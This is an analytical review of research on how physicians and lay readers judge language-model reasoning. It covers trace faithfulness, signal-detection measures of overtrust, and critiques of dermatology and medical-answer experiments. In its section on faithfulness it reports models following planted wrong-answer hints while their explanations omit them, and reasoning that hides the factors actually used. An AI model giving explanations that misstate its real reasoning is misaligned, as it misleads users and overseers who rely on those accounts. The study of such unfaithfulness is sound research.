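# How experts and lay readers trust the same language-model reasoning

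## Reasoning traces, expertise and how misplaced trust is measured

Large language models are programs that generate text in response to text. Many now respond to a question with both an answer and an account of the reasoning behind it, which may be a few sentences or many pages long. Physicians, lawyers and engineers read these accounts in subjects they trained in, while patients, clients and students read them without that training. Both groups have to decide whether to accept what they read, even though flawed reasoning is often as fluent as sound reasoning.

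It is unclear whether expertise helps with that decision. One view is that it protects readers, because someone who knows the subject will spot the bad step. Another is that experts and lay readers are about equally easy to persuade, but by different features of the text. Experts may also err in the opposite direction and reject sound reasoning. Some doubt that expertise alone has much effect. The relevant experiments differ in what readers saw, who counted as an expert and what was measured, so it takes care to tell whether two of them disagree.

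### What readers see

A reasoning model is a language model trained to generate intermediate text before its answer. The full intermediate text is the reasoning trace. Researchers usually call it a chain of thought, though they also use that name for the step-by-step text that an ordinary model produces on request. Some developers publish the trace. Researchers usually use DeepSeek R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in experiments because anyone can read its traces.

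Most users of commercial products see a shortened version of the trace, called a trace summary, instead of the trace itself. According to Anthropic's current developer documentation, the visible thinking of its Claude models is always a summary. The full reasoning is returned only as an encrypted copy, and one setting leaves out the summary as well. OpenAI and Google also show what appear to be summaries, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). In its 2025 documentation for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic wrote that summaries keep the key ideas of the full text, a claim that readers cannot check if they have only the summary. It also wrote that the first few lines of a summary are more detailed than the rest, and that the method might change.

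A post-hoc explanation is a justification that a model writes after the answer has been chosen, and it need not be the same model that produced the answer. In the skin-disease experiments in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an image classifier chose the diagnosis and a separate language model, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for it.

In that last case, the text cannot be a record of how the system reached its answer, because the classifier had finished before the language model started. A reasoning trace comes before the answer, but that does not show that the model used it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines a faithful trace as one that reflects the intermediate information the model relied on to reach its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes how a trace can fall short of this. In a faithful case, whatever in the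 prompt determines the answer passes through the trace. But a model can also carry information from the prompt straight to the answer, bypassing the trace. The trace may then look plausible, and may even agree with the answer, without having produced it.

The standard test for such a shortcut is to change part of the input and see whether the answer and the explanation change together. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, did this with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Before answering, each model gave up to five reasons and quoted a passage from the question for each. The researchers blanked out those passages one at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. But a case description often contains several findings that point to the same diagnosis,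 so removing one can leave the answer unchanged even if the model used them all. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that the models didn't rely on the reasons they gave.

The results of their other test are harder to dismiss. They added a line to the question naming a wrong option as correct, and the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude's mentioned it about half the time.

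Those were short explanations on request, and full traces may do better. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though it tested only one kind of hint. The same review describes a test of DeepSeek R1 on 445 logic puzzles, where the traces acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This strange pattern makes it hard to generalize about how faithful a given model is. Faithfulness also seems to depend on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the intermediate text to get the answer right, and that models often continue generating reasoning long after the answer has settled. When Anthropic first made Claude's raw thinking visible in 2025, it reported that its models very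 often based decisions on factors that the visible thinking did not discuss.

A reasoning trace, a summary of it and a post-hoc explanation may therefore all fail to reflect the model's computation. The summary leaves out whatever the trace leaves out and can omit more, including the step where the argument goes wrong. The post-hoc explanation has no built-in connection to the computation.

Readers may still learn something from reasoning traces. *Measuring AI Reasoning* separates faithfulness, whether a trace reflects how the model reached its answer, from validity, whether the argument supports its conclusion. A trace can accurately record mistaken reasoning, and a sound argument may not be what led the model to its answer. A careful reader can check whether the argument holds up, but even an expert cannot tell from the text alone whether it produced the answer.

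### Who counts as an expert

Studies use the word "expert" for at least three things, and these come apart in practice.

Professional training is the most common criterion for expertise because it is the easiest to check. Afolabi and colleagues recruited five licensed physicians from specialties including dermatology, radiology and anaesthetics, and excluded medical students because their status was ambiguous. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, recruited 320 medical students as a less trained group to compare with 153 primary care physicians.

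Expertise can be defined more narrowly as practice at the exact task. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 21 endoscopists classified lesions in colonoscopy videos. The ten "experts" had at least five years of colonoscopy practice and experience of judging lesions by eye. The eleven "non-experts" had performed fewer than 500 colonoscopies. All 21 would count as experts in a study that compared doctors with the public. Conversely, a medical degree does not make someone practised at naming a rash from a picture. In the dermatology experiments, primary care physicians working from photographs without help put the correct disease first only 11.5% of the time, though the task was hard and offered no list of options. Berger and colleagues also sorted participants into thirds by their accuracy without AI, regardless of credentials.

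Readers also differ in whether they already know the answer to a particular problem. Palod and colleagues asked their participants, before each science or mathematics problem, whether they knew the answer immediately, might solve it with more time, or could not solve it. A school leaver who happens to remember a problem is in a better position on that problem than a professor who has never seen it. More importantly, she doesn't need the model's reasoning, because she can compare the model's answer with her own.

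Claims that experts can spot bad reasoning need to account for what the experts already know. If a cardiologist rejects a model's wrong answer about a heart drug, she may have followed the argument and found the gap, or she may simply have known the correct dose. Both are useful, but only the first is a skill at reading model reasoning that she can still use on problems she cannot solve herself. Experiments can separate the two by choosing problems beyond the readers' ability or by collecting each reader's own answer first, but many do neither.

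When comparing experts with lay readers, it makes sense to define an expert as someone trained and practised in the subject of the reasoning. A lay reader has no training in that subject but may know a lot about others, like a physicist reading a model's analysis of a contract.

### When two groups read the same reasoning

"The same reasoning" has a strict meaning and two looser ones. In the strict sense, both groups read identical text about an identical question and are asked to make the same decision, so any difference between the groups must come from the readers. Comparing experts with lay readers calls for this design, but it is uncommon, partly because a question hard enough to challenge a specialist may make no sense to a lay reader.

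Studies that compare experts with lay readers often give the two groups different tasks and keep the system, or the style of explanation, constant. In the dermatology experiments, 623 members of the public decided whether a photograph showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, while physicians had three attempts to name the disease without a list of options. Both groups saw AI suggestions with the same four types of explanation, but the images, diagnoses and number of possible answers differed. Xu and colleagues say the two studies are "not directly comparable". A gap between the groups could reflect medical knowledge or the difference between choosing from two answers and choosing from hundreds. Medical students also did the physicians' task, which allows a cleaner comparison, but only between people with more and less medical training, since neither group was untrained.

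The other compromise is to show both groups the same text but ask them different questions. Afolabi and colleagues had physicians and lay people rate the same 90 model answers, three for each of 30 medical queries from an internet forum. These were concise answers, not reasoning traces. The physicians scored medical accuracy, logical consistency, completeness, urgency and potential harm. The lay raters scored how easy each answer was to understand, how easy it was to act on, and how trustworthy it was. Correlating the two sets of scores can show whether lay trust rises with medical accuracy. But the correlation would be the same if every lay rater had added a full point to every trust score. Such data can therefore show that the two groups respond to different things, but not that one group trusts the answers more than the other does.

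### Three ways to measure misplaced trust

Overtrust means accepting model reasoning or answers that are wrong. To measure it, a researcher needs a set of items whose correctness is known in advance and a record of which ones each reader accepted. Two rates then describe a reader: H, the share of sound items that the reader accepts, and F, the share of flawed items that the reader accepts. (Most studies score an item by whether its final answer is right. For simplicity, suppose that sound reasoning always ends in a right answer and flawed reasoning in a wrong one, though in real model output the link is looser.)

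The false trust rate, which Palod and colleagues define and use in their experiment, starts from what the reader accepted and asks how much of it was wrong:

false trust rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

If p is the share of items that are sound, this equals (1 − p)F ÷ (pH + (1 − p)F). It is the number that matters to anyone affected by the reader's decisions. But as Palod and colleagues point out, a reader can minimize it by rejecting everything. Strictly, the formula then divides zero by zero, but a reader who accepts only the rare text that seems beyond doubt will score very well and get almost no use out of the model.

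Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, deals with this by splitting a reader's behaviour into two parts. Suppose every piece of reasoning strikes the reader as convincing to some degree. Sound pieces strike her as more convincing on average, but the two ranges overlap. The reader sets a bar and accepts whatever clears it. *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* gives the usual vocabulary, in which a correct "yes" is a hit, a mistaken "yes" is a false alarm, and the bar is the criterion. Berger and colleagues apply the scheme to advice from AI systems. H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and the two parts are

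d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the mean of a normal curve, in standard deviations. It turns 50% into 0, 80% into about 0.84 and 20% into about −0.84. Discrimination, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how far apart sound and flawed reasoning lie in the reader's impressions. It is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. The acceptance threshold, c, is negative for a lenient reader, positive for a strict one and zero for a reader who leans neither way. The formulas make the simplifying assumption that impressions of sound and flawed reasoning spread equally widely around their averages, which is not always true.

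Three invented readers show how the measures pull apart. Each reads 100 pieces of reasoning, of which 50 are sound.

| Reader | Accepts of sound | Accepts of flawed | False trust rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 43% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| B | 80% | 30% | 27% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| C | 50% | 28% | 36% | 0.58 | +0.29 |

Reader A accepts 40 sound pieces and 30 flawed ones, so about 43% of the 70 accepted pieces are flawed. Reader B also accepts 40 sound pieces but only 15 flawed ones. Reader B judges better, with a d′ more than twice Reader A's.

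Reader C accepts 25 sound pieces and 14 flawed ones, for a false trust rate of about 36%, which is lower than A's. C tells sound from flawed no better than A does, since their d′ is practically the same, but applies a stricter threshold, by about 0.84 standard deviations. If C were a physician and A a patient, the data would show only that the physician rejects more reasoning of both kinds. Reporting only false trust, or only the share of errors accepted, would wrongly suggest that medical training helps people see through bad reasoning.

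Many studies report neither rate and instead ask people how much they trust the system, perhaps on a scale from one to five. All three readers might answer "four". This overall score does not measure how much of the trust was misplaced, because it is not tied to whether particular items were sound or flawed. It is also a single number, and measuring discrimination takes two. The acceptance threshold remains unknown too, because nobody knows what a person who circles "four" would accept, or whether a specialist's "four" means the same as a patient's. Ratings are more useful when readers rate every item and the researcher compares the ratings of sound and flawed items. Even then, readers may rate flawed items as highly as sound ones. Palod and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw responses one at a time rated those with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy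 than those with genuine ones.

Comparing acceptance rates between studies can also mislead, because studies may count different cases. In the example, H and F cover every item. Berger and colleagues count only the cases in which the person's own judgement differed from the system's, reasoning that someone who already agrees has no decision to make. In ten pooled datasets, mostly with image classifiers and other systems that were not language models, people accepted correct advice against their own view 34% of the time and incorrect advice about 20% of the time. These averages give a d′ of roughly 0.43 and a threshold of about +0.63, which makes people look reluctant to accept advice, but the same people would look much more accepting if every item were counted.

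### What strictness costs as models improve

The even split between sound and flawed reasoning makes reader C's judgment look better than it is. Suppose the model is better and 90 of the 100 pieces are sound, while A and C accept sound and flawed reasoning at the same rates as before.

| Sound pieces in 100 | Reader | Sound pieces rejected | Flawed pieces accepted | False trust rate | Correct verdicts |
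|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | A | 10 | 30 | 43% | 60 |
| 50 | C | 25 | 14 | 36% | 61 |
| 90 | A | 18 | 6 | 8% | 76 |
| 90 | C | 45 | 3 | 6% | 52 |

With the weaker model, C rejects 15 more sound pieces than A but also 16 more flawed ones, so the gains and losses from C's strictness roughly cancel. With the better model, C rejects 27 more sound pieces than A and only about three more flawed ones. C is then right only slightly more than half the time, and both readers do worse than someone who accepts everything unread, who is right 90 times out of 100.

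Whether that makes C's strictness a mistake depends on how much harm each kind of error does. When 90% of the reasoning is sound, C's threshold is better than A's only if accepting one flawed piece does more than about eight times as much harm as rejecting one sound piece. Accepting a flawed drug dose may well do that much harm, but accepting a flawed draft itinerary will not. A reader whose threshold is stricter than the harm justifies has overcorrected, and rejects sound reasoning they would have done better to accept. Reader A's lean towards acceptance becomes deference at its extreme, where the reader follows the model whether it is right or wrong.

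How readily readers should accept a system's advice also depends on their own ability. In Berger and colleagues' model, a lenient threshold for accepting advice works better when the system is more accurate than the person, and a strict one works better when the person is more accurate. In one of their examples, people trying to pick out fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time unaided, while the system was right 87% of the time. They would have done better by taking more of its advice, even without getting better at telling good advice from bad. A strict threshold can therefore be sensible for a specialist who outperforms the system but become an overcorrection once the specialist no longer does.

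In the example, reader A's false trust rate also fell from 43% to 8%, although reader A did not change. The rate depends on both the reader and the mixture of items, so a rate from a study with half its answers wrong is hard to compare with one from a study with a sixth wrong. Palod and colleagues deliberately made half of their answers wrong, because false trust is rare with a near-perfect model whatever readers do. In the dermatology experiments, the system was right on 83% of the public's images and about 79% of the physicians'. In theory, discrimination does not depend on the mixture in this way. In practice, a better model's remaining errors may be subtler than those it no longer makes, and a reader who sees few errors may stop looking for them. F would then rise as the model improved, and the 8% would be too low.

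## The view that expertise protects readers from flawed reasoning

A physician who reads a model's explanation of a rash usually has some idea of her own about what it is. She also knows what the suggested disease normally looks like and what else resembles it, so she can notice where the explanation does not fit. A patient has much less to compare the explanation with. It may be most of the evidence he has, and if it is fluent and mentions things he can see on his own skin, he has no particular reason to doubt it.

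The case that expertise protects readers rests on a difference in how experts and non-experts use an explanation. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes the biomedical informatics researcher Orson Xu as explaining that clinicians check the AI against their own training, while a non-expert may use the same explanation "to form an opinion in the first place". Xu and colleagues describe medical expertise as a "cognitive firewall". They also suggest why written explanations are riskier than other kinds for people without that expertise. A heat map or a set of similar photographs takes effort to interpret, but a few sentences can link visible features to a diagnosis in a way that seems complete. The text may even change what readers see, so that someone who reads that a mole has an irregular border looks again at an ambiguous border and decides that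 it is irregular.

If this account is right, experts should show better discrimination than lay readers, and not only a stricter acceptance threshold.

### The dermatology experiments

The main evidence for the view comes from dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, which first appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and were published in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about the published version from his university department, Columbia DBMI, Xu puts the two main effects on lay readers at about 13% and 21%. These match the preprint's more detailed figures.

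The 623 lay participants first took a short tutorial on telling melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole. It taught them a standard checklist of warning signs, including asymmetry, irregular borders and multiple colours, and gave them two practice questions. Each participant then judged 12 photographs, and the AI system was right about exactly ten of them. The 153 physicians and 320 medical students had the harder task of naming the disease. They also judged 12 photographs each, and the AI was right about 9.5 of them on average.

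The researchers chose photographs that would produce these success rates. The rate in the lay study was close to the system's real accuracy, but the physicians' system was much less accurate than it appeared in the experiment. In the researchers' tests, it averaged only 48% across the four diseases that made up most of the physicians' cases.

Each participant saw the AI's diagnoses in one of four forms. One form showed only the diagnosis and the system's confidence in it. The others added a heat map of the image regions that had influenced the prediction, three similar photographs, or a short explanation written by the language model GPT-4V. Some participants gave their own answer first and then revised it with the AI's help, while others saw the AI's diagnosis from the start and reconsidered their answer after the AI's diagnosis had disappeared. This made eight conditions, with only about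 19 physicians in each.

### Lay readers followed written explanations in both directions

With AI help, lay participants' accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, nearly all because they mistook fewer harmless moles for cancer. Their accuracy rose by 11.1 points on harmless moles but by only half a point on melanomas, an increase that could easily be chance.

Right and wrong advice have very different effects on lay accuracy, which the average does not show. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each form of advice.

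| What lay readers saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each photograph had only two possible answers, so anyone who was wrong when the AI was wrong gave the same answer as the AI. The "AI wrong" column shows how much more often people gave that wrong answer after seeing it from the AI, which makes it a fairly direct measure of overtrust.

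Forms of advice that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. In every row, the loss is about 1.6 or 1.7 times the gain. The forms seem to differ mainly in how strongly they persuaded readers to accept the AI's answer, and none clearly helped readers work out when to reject it.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Zewe that wrong advice hurt performance more than right advice helped. Part of this imbalance comes from how accurate readers were without advice. People who are right 70% of the time can gain at most 30 percentage points from right advice but can lose up to 70 from wrong advice. If unaided readers did equally well on the photographs the AI got right and those it got wrong, then right advice with a written explanation corrected about 44% of the answers that would have been wrong, while wrong advice with an explanation turned about 30% of the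 answers that would have been right into wrong ones. That would mean lay readers had some ability to tell good advice from bad. They would have had less, and perhaps none, if unaided readers did worse on the photographs the AI got wrong.

The errors in the written explanations were hard for a beginner to see. According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V rarely invented clinical signs, but it often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to make out. In one case the system had labelled an atypical but benign mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the label by noting that the two halves of the mole did not match. Such a mole can look irregular without being cancerous, but asymmetry was on the checklist that participants had just learned and that the researchers had told GPT-4V to follow. A careful participant could have compared the explanation with everything she knew about melanoma and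 found that it fitted. This supports the view that protection takes real expertise, since a few minutes of training did not give readers enough knowledge to check the explanations well.

Lay readers also benefited from poor written explanations. Three dermatologists scored the explanations for correctness and informativeness, and the researchers classed an explanation as poor if it averaged below 3 out of 5 on either measure. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, lay accuracy improved by about 12 points more with written explanations than with heat maps, and by about 9 points more than with similar photographs. Good written explanations had no clear advantage. Zewe makes the stronger claim that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The preprint's estimates point that way. When the AI was right, poor written explanations improved accuracy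 by roughly ten points more than good ones did, but the preprint contains no direct test of this difference. The dermatologists also agreed only moderately about which explanations were good.

Explanations that the dermatologists rated highly did not protect lay readers when the AI's diagnosis was wrong. Among these explanations, the written ones lowered lay readers' accuracy by about 12 points more than the heat maps did. When the AI was wrong, lay readers' confidence also matched their accuracy less well with written explanations than with the other forms of advice.

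### How accurate the AI must be for explanations to help

It may seem to follow that lay readers would be better off without written explanations, but this depends on how often the AI is right. Let *a* be the share of cases in which it is right, and assume that the effects in the table stay the same whatever *a* is. The average change in lay accuracy, compared with no AI, is then

written explanation: 13.4*a* − 21.1(1 − *a*)

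bare prediction: 8.6*a* − 14.6(1 − *a*)

Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation adds 4.8 points when the AI is right and subtracts 6.5 when it is wrong. It therefore gives a net gain only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 ÷ (4.8 + 6.5)).

An AI that is right 58% of the time makes lay readers about 1.3 points less accurate than they would be alone, whether it gives a bare prediction or a written explanation. The written explanation becomes better than no AI when the AI is right about 61% of the time, and the bare prediction at about 63%. On these figures, whenever the AI is accurate enough to help lay readers at all, they get more answers right with a written explanation than with a bare prediction. In the experiment, where the AI was right 83% of the time, written explanations made lay readers overtrust the AI more but still left them about three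 points more accurate on average than bare predictions did.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. At 83% accuracy, showing the prediction alone is better if each additional error from wrong advice does more than about 3.7 times as much harm as each additional correct answer does good. A missed melanoma could easily be that harmful, while an unnecessary appointment probably isn't. The calculation also assumes that the effects stay constant, which is doubtful because people who keep noticing errors would presumably start to trust the AI less.

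The 58% break-even point is also a rough estimate. In the preprint's adjusted analysis, neither the extra gain from written explanations when the advice was right (p = 0.18) nor the extra loss when it was wrong (p = 0.11) is statistically significant by itself. Only the combined effect, a wider gap between the results of right and wrong advice, is significant (p = 0.03). This is reasonable evidence that written explanations made lay readers' results depend more on whether the AI was right, but the true break-even point could differ noticeably from 58%.

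### Physicians had little accuracy to lose

The physicians' results look very different. AI advice raised the share of cases in which they put the correct disease first by 21.5 points, from 11.5%, and the share in which any of their three answers was correct by 43.5 points, from 16.1%. When the AI was wrong, the estimated changes in their accuracy ranged from zero to a gain of about two points across the four forms of advice, and none was statistically significant. Written explanations, which had lowered lay readers' accuracy by 21 points, did not seem to lower physicians' accuracy.

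Xu and colleagues call physicians resilient because of this result, although they acknowledge that studies outside dermatology have found that AI misled medical experts too. However, wrong advice can only lower a physician's accuracy on cases she would have got right without it. If physicians without advice were right on 11.5% of the cases where the AI was wrong, their accuracy could have dropped by at most 11.5 points, about half the drop among lay readers.

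Wrong advice could also have changed very few correct answers. On average, each physician saw wrong advice on about 2.5 cases and would have solved about 0.3 cases of those 2.5 alone. Only physicians who answered before seeing the AI's advice had an initial answer that it could change. If they made up half of the 153 physicians, they had about 22 correct answers in total that wrong advice could have changed, or five or six for each form of advice. Finding no significant drop in so few answers is weak evidence that physicians resist bad advice.

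In most of the cases where the AI was wrong, the physician would have been wrong without it. She might have kept her own wrong diagnosis or replaced it with the AI's. Only replacing it is overtrust, but accuracy is the same either way. Telling the two apart requires knowing how often physicians gave the AI's wrong diagnosis as their own, which neither the preprint nor its supplement reports. It happened at least occasionally, since the preprint illustrates some cases in which physicians followed the AI to a wrong diagnosis. The physicians typed their diagnoses, so the researchers should be able to count these cases.

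With the AI's help, physicians listed the correct disease in about 60% of cases but put it first in only about 33%. They often seem to have added the AI's suggestion to their list without making it their leading diagnosis. They may have done the same with wrong suggestions, which would not have affected their accuracy. A physician who always put the AI's diagnosis first would have been right about 79% of the time, so physicians held back from much of the right advice as well, at least when choosing their first answer. A strict threshold for accepting advice could produce this pattern even if they were poor at telling right advice from wrong.

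Lay participants had more accuracy to lose because they had only two answers to choose from. People without medical training also start with low accuracy when they must identify a condition from many possibilities. *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which people identified skin conditions from photographs. The control group was right 7.9% of the time, and the group given AI predictions was right 22.8% of the time. If the control group had received only wrong advice, its accuracy could have fallen by at most 7.9 points, so it might also have looked resilient by the measure that makes physicians look resilient.

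The physicians' confidence gives the view more support. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the language model and so thought harder about their answers. Another possible reason is that most of the advice was right, so physicians who accepted more of it would have become more accurate, and probably more confident, without judging any individual explanation well. That would not explain why confidence still matched accuracy better with written explanations than with other kinds when the AI was wrong. But physicians got so few of those cases right that the comparison is weak evidence.

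### Physicians and students on the same task

Comparing physicians with medical students avoids the problem of different tasks. Xu and colleagues found that, after adjustment for other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.04). It was also 7.3 percentage points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less (p = 0.005). Both differences are in the direction we would expect if expertise protects readers.

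The problem is that Xu and colleagues counted participants as "deferential" if they got every case wrong on which the AI was wrong, even if they hadn't given the AI's answer or changed their minds. A lay participant who ignored the AI and was right 70% of the time would get both of the relevant photographs wrong, and so count as deferential, about 9% of the time. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get all 2.5 relevant cases wrong, and so count as deferential, about 74% of the time.

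This affects the comparison with students, who probably knew less dermatology. Suppose students were right 8.5% of the time without help, three percentage points less often than the physicians. If both groups ignored the AI, about 80% of the students and 74% of the physicians would count as deferential. That gap is almost as large as the one the researchers found, and it would arise without any difference in trust. Their analysis adjusts for knowledge of skin disease and years of experience, but adjusting for such broad categories is unlikely to remove all the difference in skill.

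The same problem affects another of their findings, that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI. Among lay people, deferential participants were 65.8% accurate and the rest 72.5%, and the difference among physicians was larger. Weaker readers may well rely on the AI more, but the definition of deference would produce some of this difference anyway, because weaker readers are also more likely to be wrong on their own about the cases the AI gets wrong.

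Columbia DBMI claims that physicians' resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience", but the preprint's figures don't show a steady trend. Compared with participants who had one to three years of experience, the deferential share was 16 percentage points lower among those with 10 to 20 years. It was only 4 points lower among those with 5 to 10 years and 3 points lower among those with more than 20, and neither difference was statistically significant. A better predictor was a test of three short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, such as how long a patch of mould takes to cover half a loaf if it doubles every day. Each additional point on this test was associated with a deferential share about 4 percentage points lower, so the gap between a score of zero and a perfect score was about twice the gap between students and physicians. Some of the resilience attributed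 to medical expertise may come from a general habit of checking first impressions.

Even if students did follow the AI more than physicians did, it isn't clear that physicians were better at telling right advice from wrong. Xu and colleagues write that students relied on the AI more "regardless of AI correctness". If students accepted more of both right and wrong advice, they may simply have had a lower threshold for accepting advice. The protective view holds only if physicians rejected wrong advice in particular.

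### When the AI answers first

Columbia DBMI describes one weak point in the protection that expertise gave physicians: they deferred more when they saw the AI's diagnosis before making their own. Among physicians given written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's diagnosis came first. Among lay people, it was about 8 points higher on average across the four forms of advice.

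These differences are uncertain. After adjustment, the estimate for physicians with written explanations falls to 12 points and is not statistically significant (p = 0.15). For physicians who saw only the prediction, the order made almost no difference. None of the differences among lay people is significant either, and the order did not affect either group's final accuracy. As before, the measure can't distinguish physicians who followed wrong advice from those who would have been wrong without it.

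If the effect is real, it would partly fit the protective view. A physician who has already committed to a diagnosis can compare it with the AI's, while one who sees the AI's diagnosis first may not form one independently. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. But the protection would then be narrower than the image of a firewall suggests, because it would depend on the expert having worked on the problem first. Experts often turn to a model because they haven't done that work, or because the problem is too hard for them to solve alone.

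### Checking the explanation or checking the diagnosis

The experiment gives little evidence that expertise helps people find flaws in reasoning, as opposed to recognizing a wrong conclusion. When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy was about as stable when they saw only its prediction as when they also saw a written explanation. Those who saw only the prediction had the photograph, the name of a disease and a confidence level, but no reasoning to check. If they resisted wrong advice, they must have done so by judging whether the disease fitted the photograph. Physicians who got an explanation could have done the same without reading it closely.

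The written explanations gave readers little opportunity to do more. The researchers told GPT-4V to justify the diagnosis as briefly as possible, to use bullet points and to list only criteria it was certain of. They did not ask for evidence against the diagnosis or for other diseases that might explain the same signs. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may have made the explanations sound more confident. The result was a one-sided list of observations with few reasoning steps to object to. A reasoning trace might have shown the model dismissing another disease for a bad reason, and a dermatologist could have objected to that step even if she was unsure of the diagnosis.

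## The view that experts and lay readers are persuaded by different features

A lay reader who cannot check a medical explanation must judge it by other features, such as clarity, a confident tone and medical vocabulary. Medical vocabulary alone probably won't persuade a physician, but she may be persuaded by an explanation that covers the alternatives, mentions a familiar guideline and follows the order in which her colleagues present a case. A wrong explanation can have all of these features. On this view, medical training changes which features persuade a reader, so flawed reasoning can mislead both groups.

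There is a plausible argument for this view. In human writing, professional form is fairly good evidence of professional knowledge, because it usually takes years of training to produce. A physician who gives some weight to form will therefore mostly judge her colleagues' writing correctly. But a language model can produce the same form whether or not the content is right, so the same habit may mislead her when she reads a model's output.

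Both this view and the protective view predict that lay readers will accept some flawed text that experts reject, so that result alone doesn't distinguish them. They differ in what they predict about experts. To test this view, a researcher could take a flawed piece of reasoning and write a second version that differs only in an irrelevant feature, such as technical detail with no bearing on the conclusion. If experts accept the flawed reasoning more often when it has that feature (a rise in F, as defined earlier), the feature persuades them. H may rise as well, which would mean that the feature had lowered their acceptance threshold without changing their discrimination, but they would still be accepting more flawed reasoning for no good reason.

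### Physicians and lay readers on the same 90 answers

Afolabi and colleagues showed their 90 medical answers, without the models' names, to five physicians and ten lay readers. The physicians were mostly residents. The lay readers were all students or graduates and averaged about 25 years old. The table gives each group's mean ratings on scales from 1 to 5.

| Scale | Raters | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
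|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Physicians | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Medical accuracy | Physicians | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Appropriate urgency | Physicians | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.43 |
| Potential harm (lower is better) | Physicians | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Logical consistency | Physicians | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Actionability | Lay readers | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Ease of understanding | Lay readers | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
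| Trustworthiness | Lay readers | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

The physicians clearly preferred ChatGPT's answers, while lay readers' trust ratings differed by only 0.15 points between the highest-rated and lowest-rated models. Afolabi and colleagues describe the lay ratings as uniformly favourable, with little separation between models, but this is true only of trust and not of the other two scales. Lay readers ranked the models on actionability in the same order as the physicians ranked them on accuracy, with a gap of 0.7 points between the highest and lowest. Their ranking for ease of understanding was the reverse. They apparently noticed that ChatGPT gave clearer steps in harder language, and these impressions may have cancelled out when they rated trust. The physicians rated the models almost equally on logical consistency, the scale closest to the quality of the reasoning.

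The wording of the questions may explain much of the flat trust score. The survey defined trustworthiness for lay readers as whether an answer sounded "reliable and believable", and its examples contrasted advice to see a doctor about severe chest pain with a claim that herbal tea cures heart attacks. Almost any answer from a current model would score well by that standard. The physicians were asked whether the answers were medically correct. They also found few gross errors, flagging invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings for each model.

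Model averages can hide agreement about individual answers, so the researchers also correlated the two groups' ratings. The next table shows how closely lay trust followed each of the physicians' scores across the 30 answers from each model. Asterisks mark correlations that are significant at the 5% level.

| Physicians' rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | 0.50* | 0.11 | 0.45* |
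| Medical accuracy | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.47* |
| Completeness | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.22 |
| Appropriate urgency | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.20 |
| Potential harm | −0.34 | −0.01 | −0.14 |

Lay readers placed more trust in answers that physicians considered accurate when the answers came from Gemini, but not when they came from ChatGPT or Claude. This contrast is weak evidence because there were only 30 answers per model, so even the gap between correlations of 0.47 and 0.03 could be due to chance. Eight of the 45 correlations, which include those for actionability and ease of understanding, were significant. About two would be significant by chance alone.

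Disagreement within each group also limits how high the correlations can go. The reliability of the averaged ratings was 0.49 for the physicians and 0.50 for the lay readers, on a scale where 1 means that another panel of the same kind would give the same scores. Even if both groups had the same underlying opinion of every answer, ratings this noisy would correlate at only about 0.5 (the square root of 0.49 × 0.50). The correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 are therefore about as high as they could be. This limit is approximate, because the researchers give only one reliability figure for each group and individual scales may differ. These figures are for whole panels; by the standard formula, one physician's ratings would have a reliability of about 0.16 and one lay reader's about 0.09, so a single physician would also be a poor judge of these answers.

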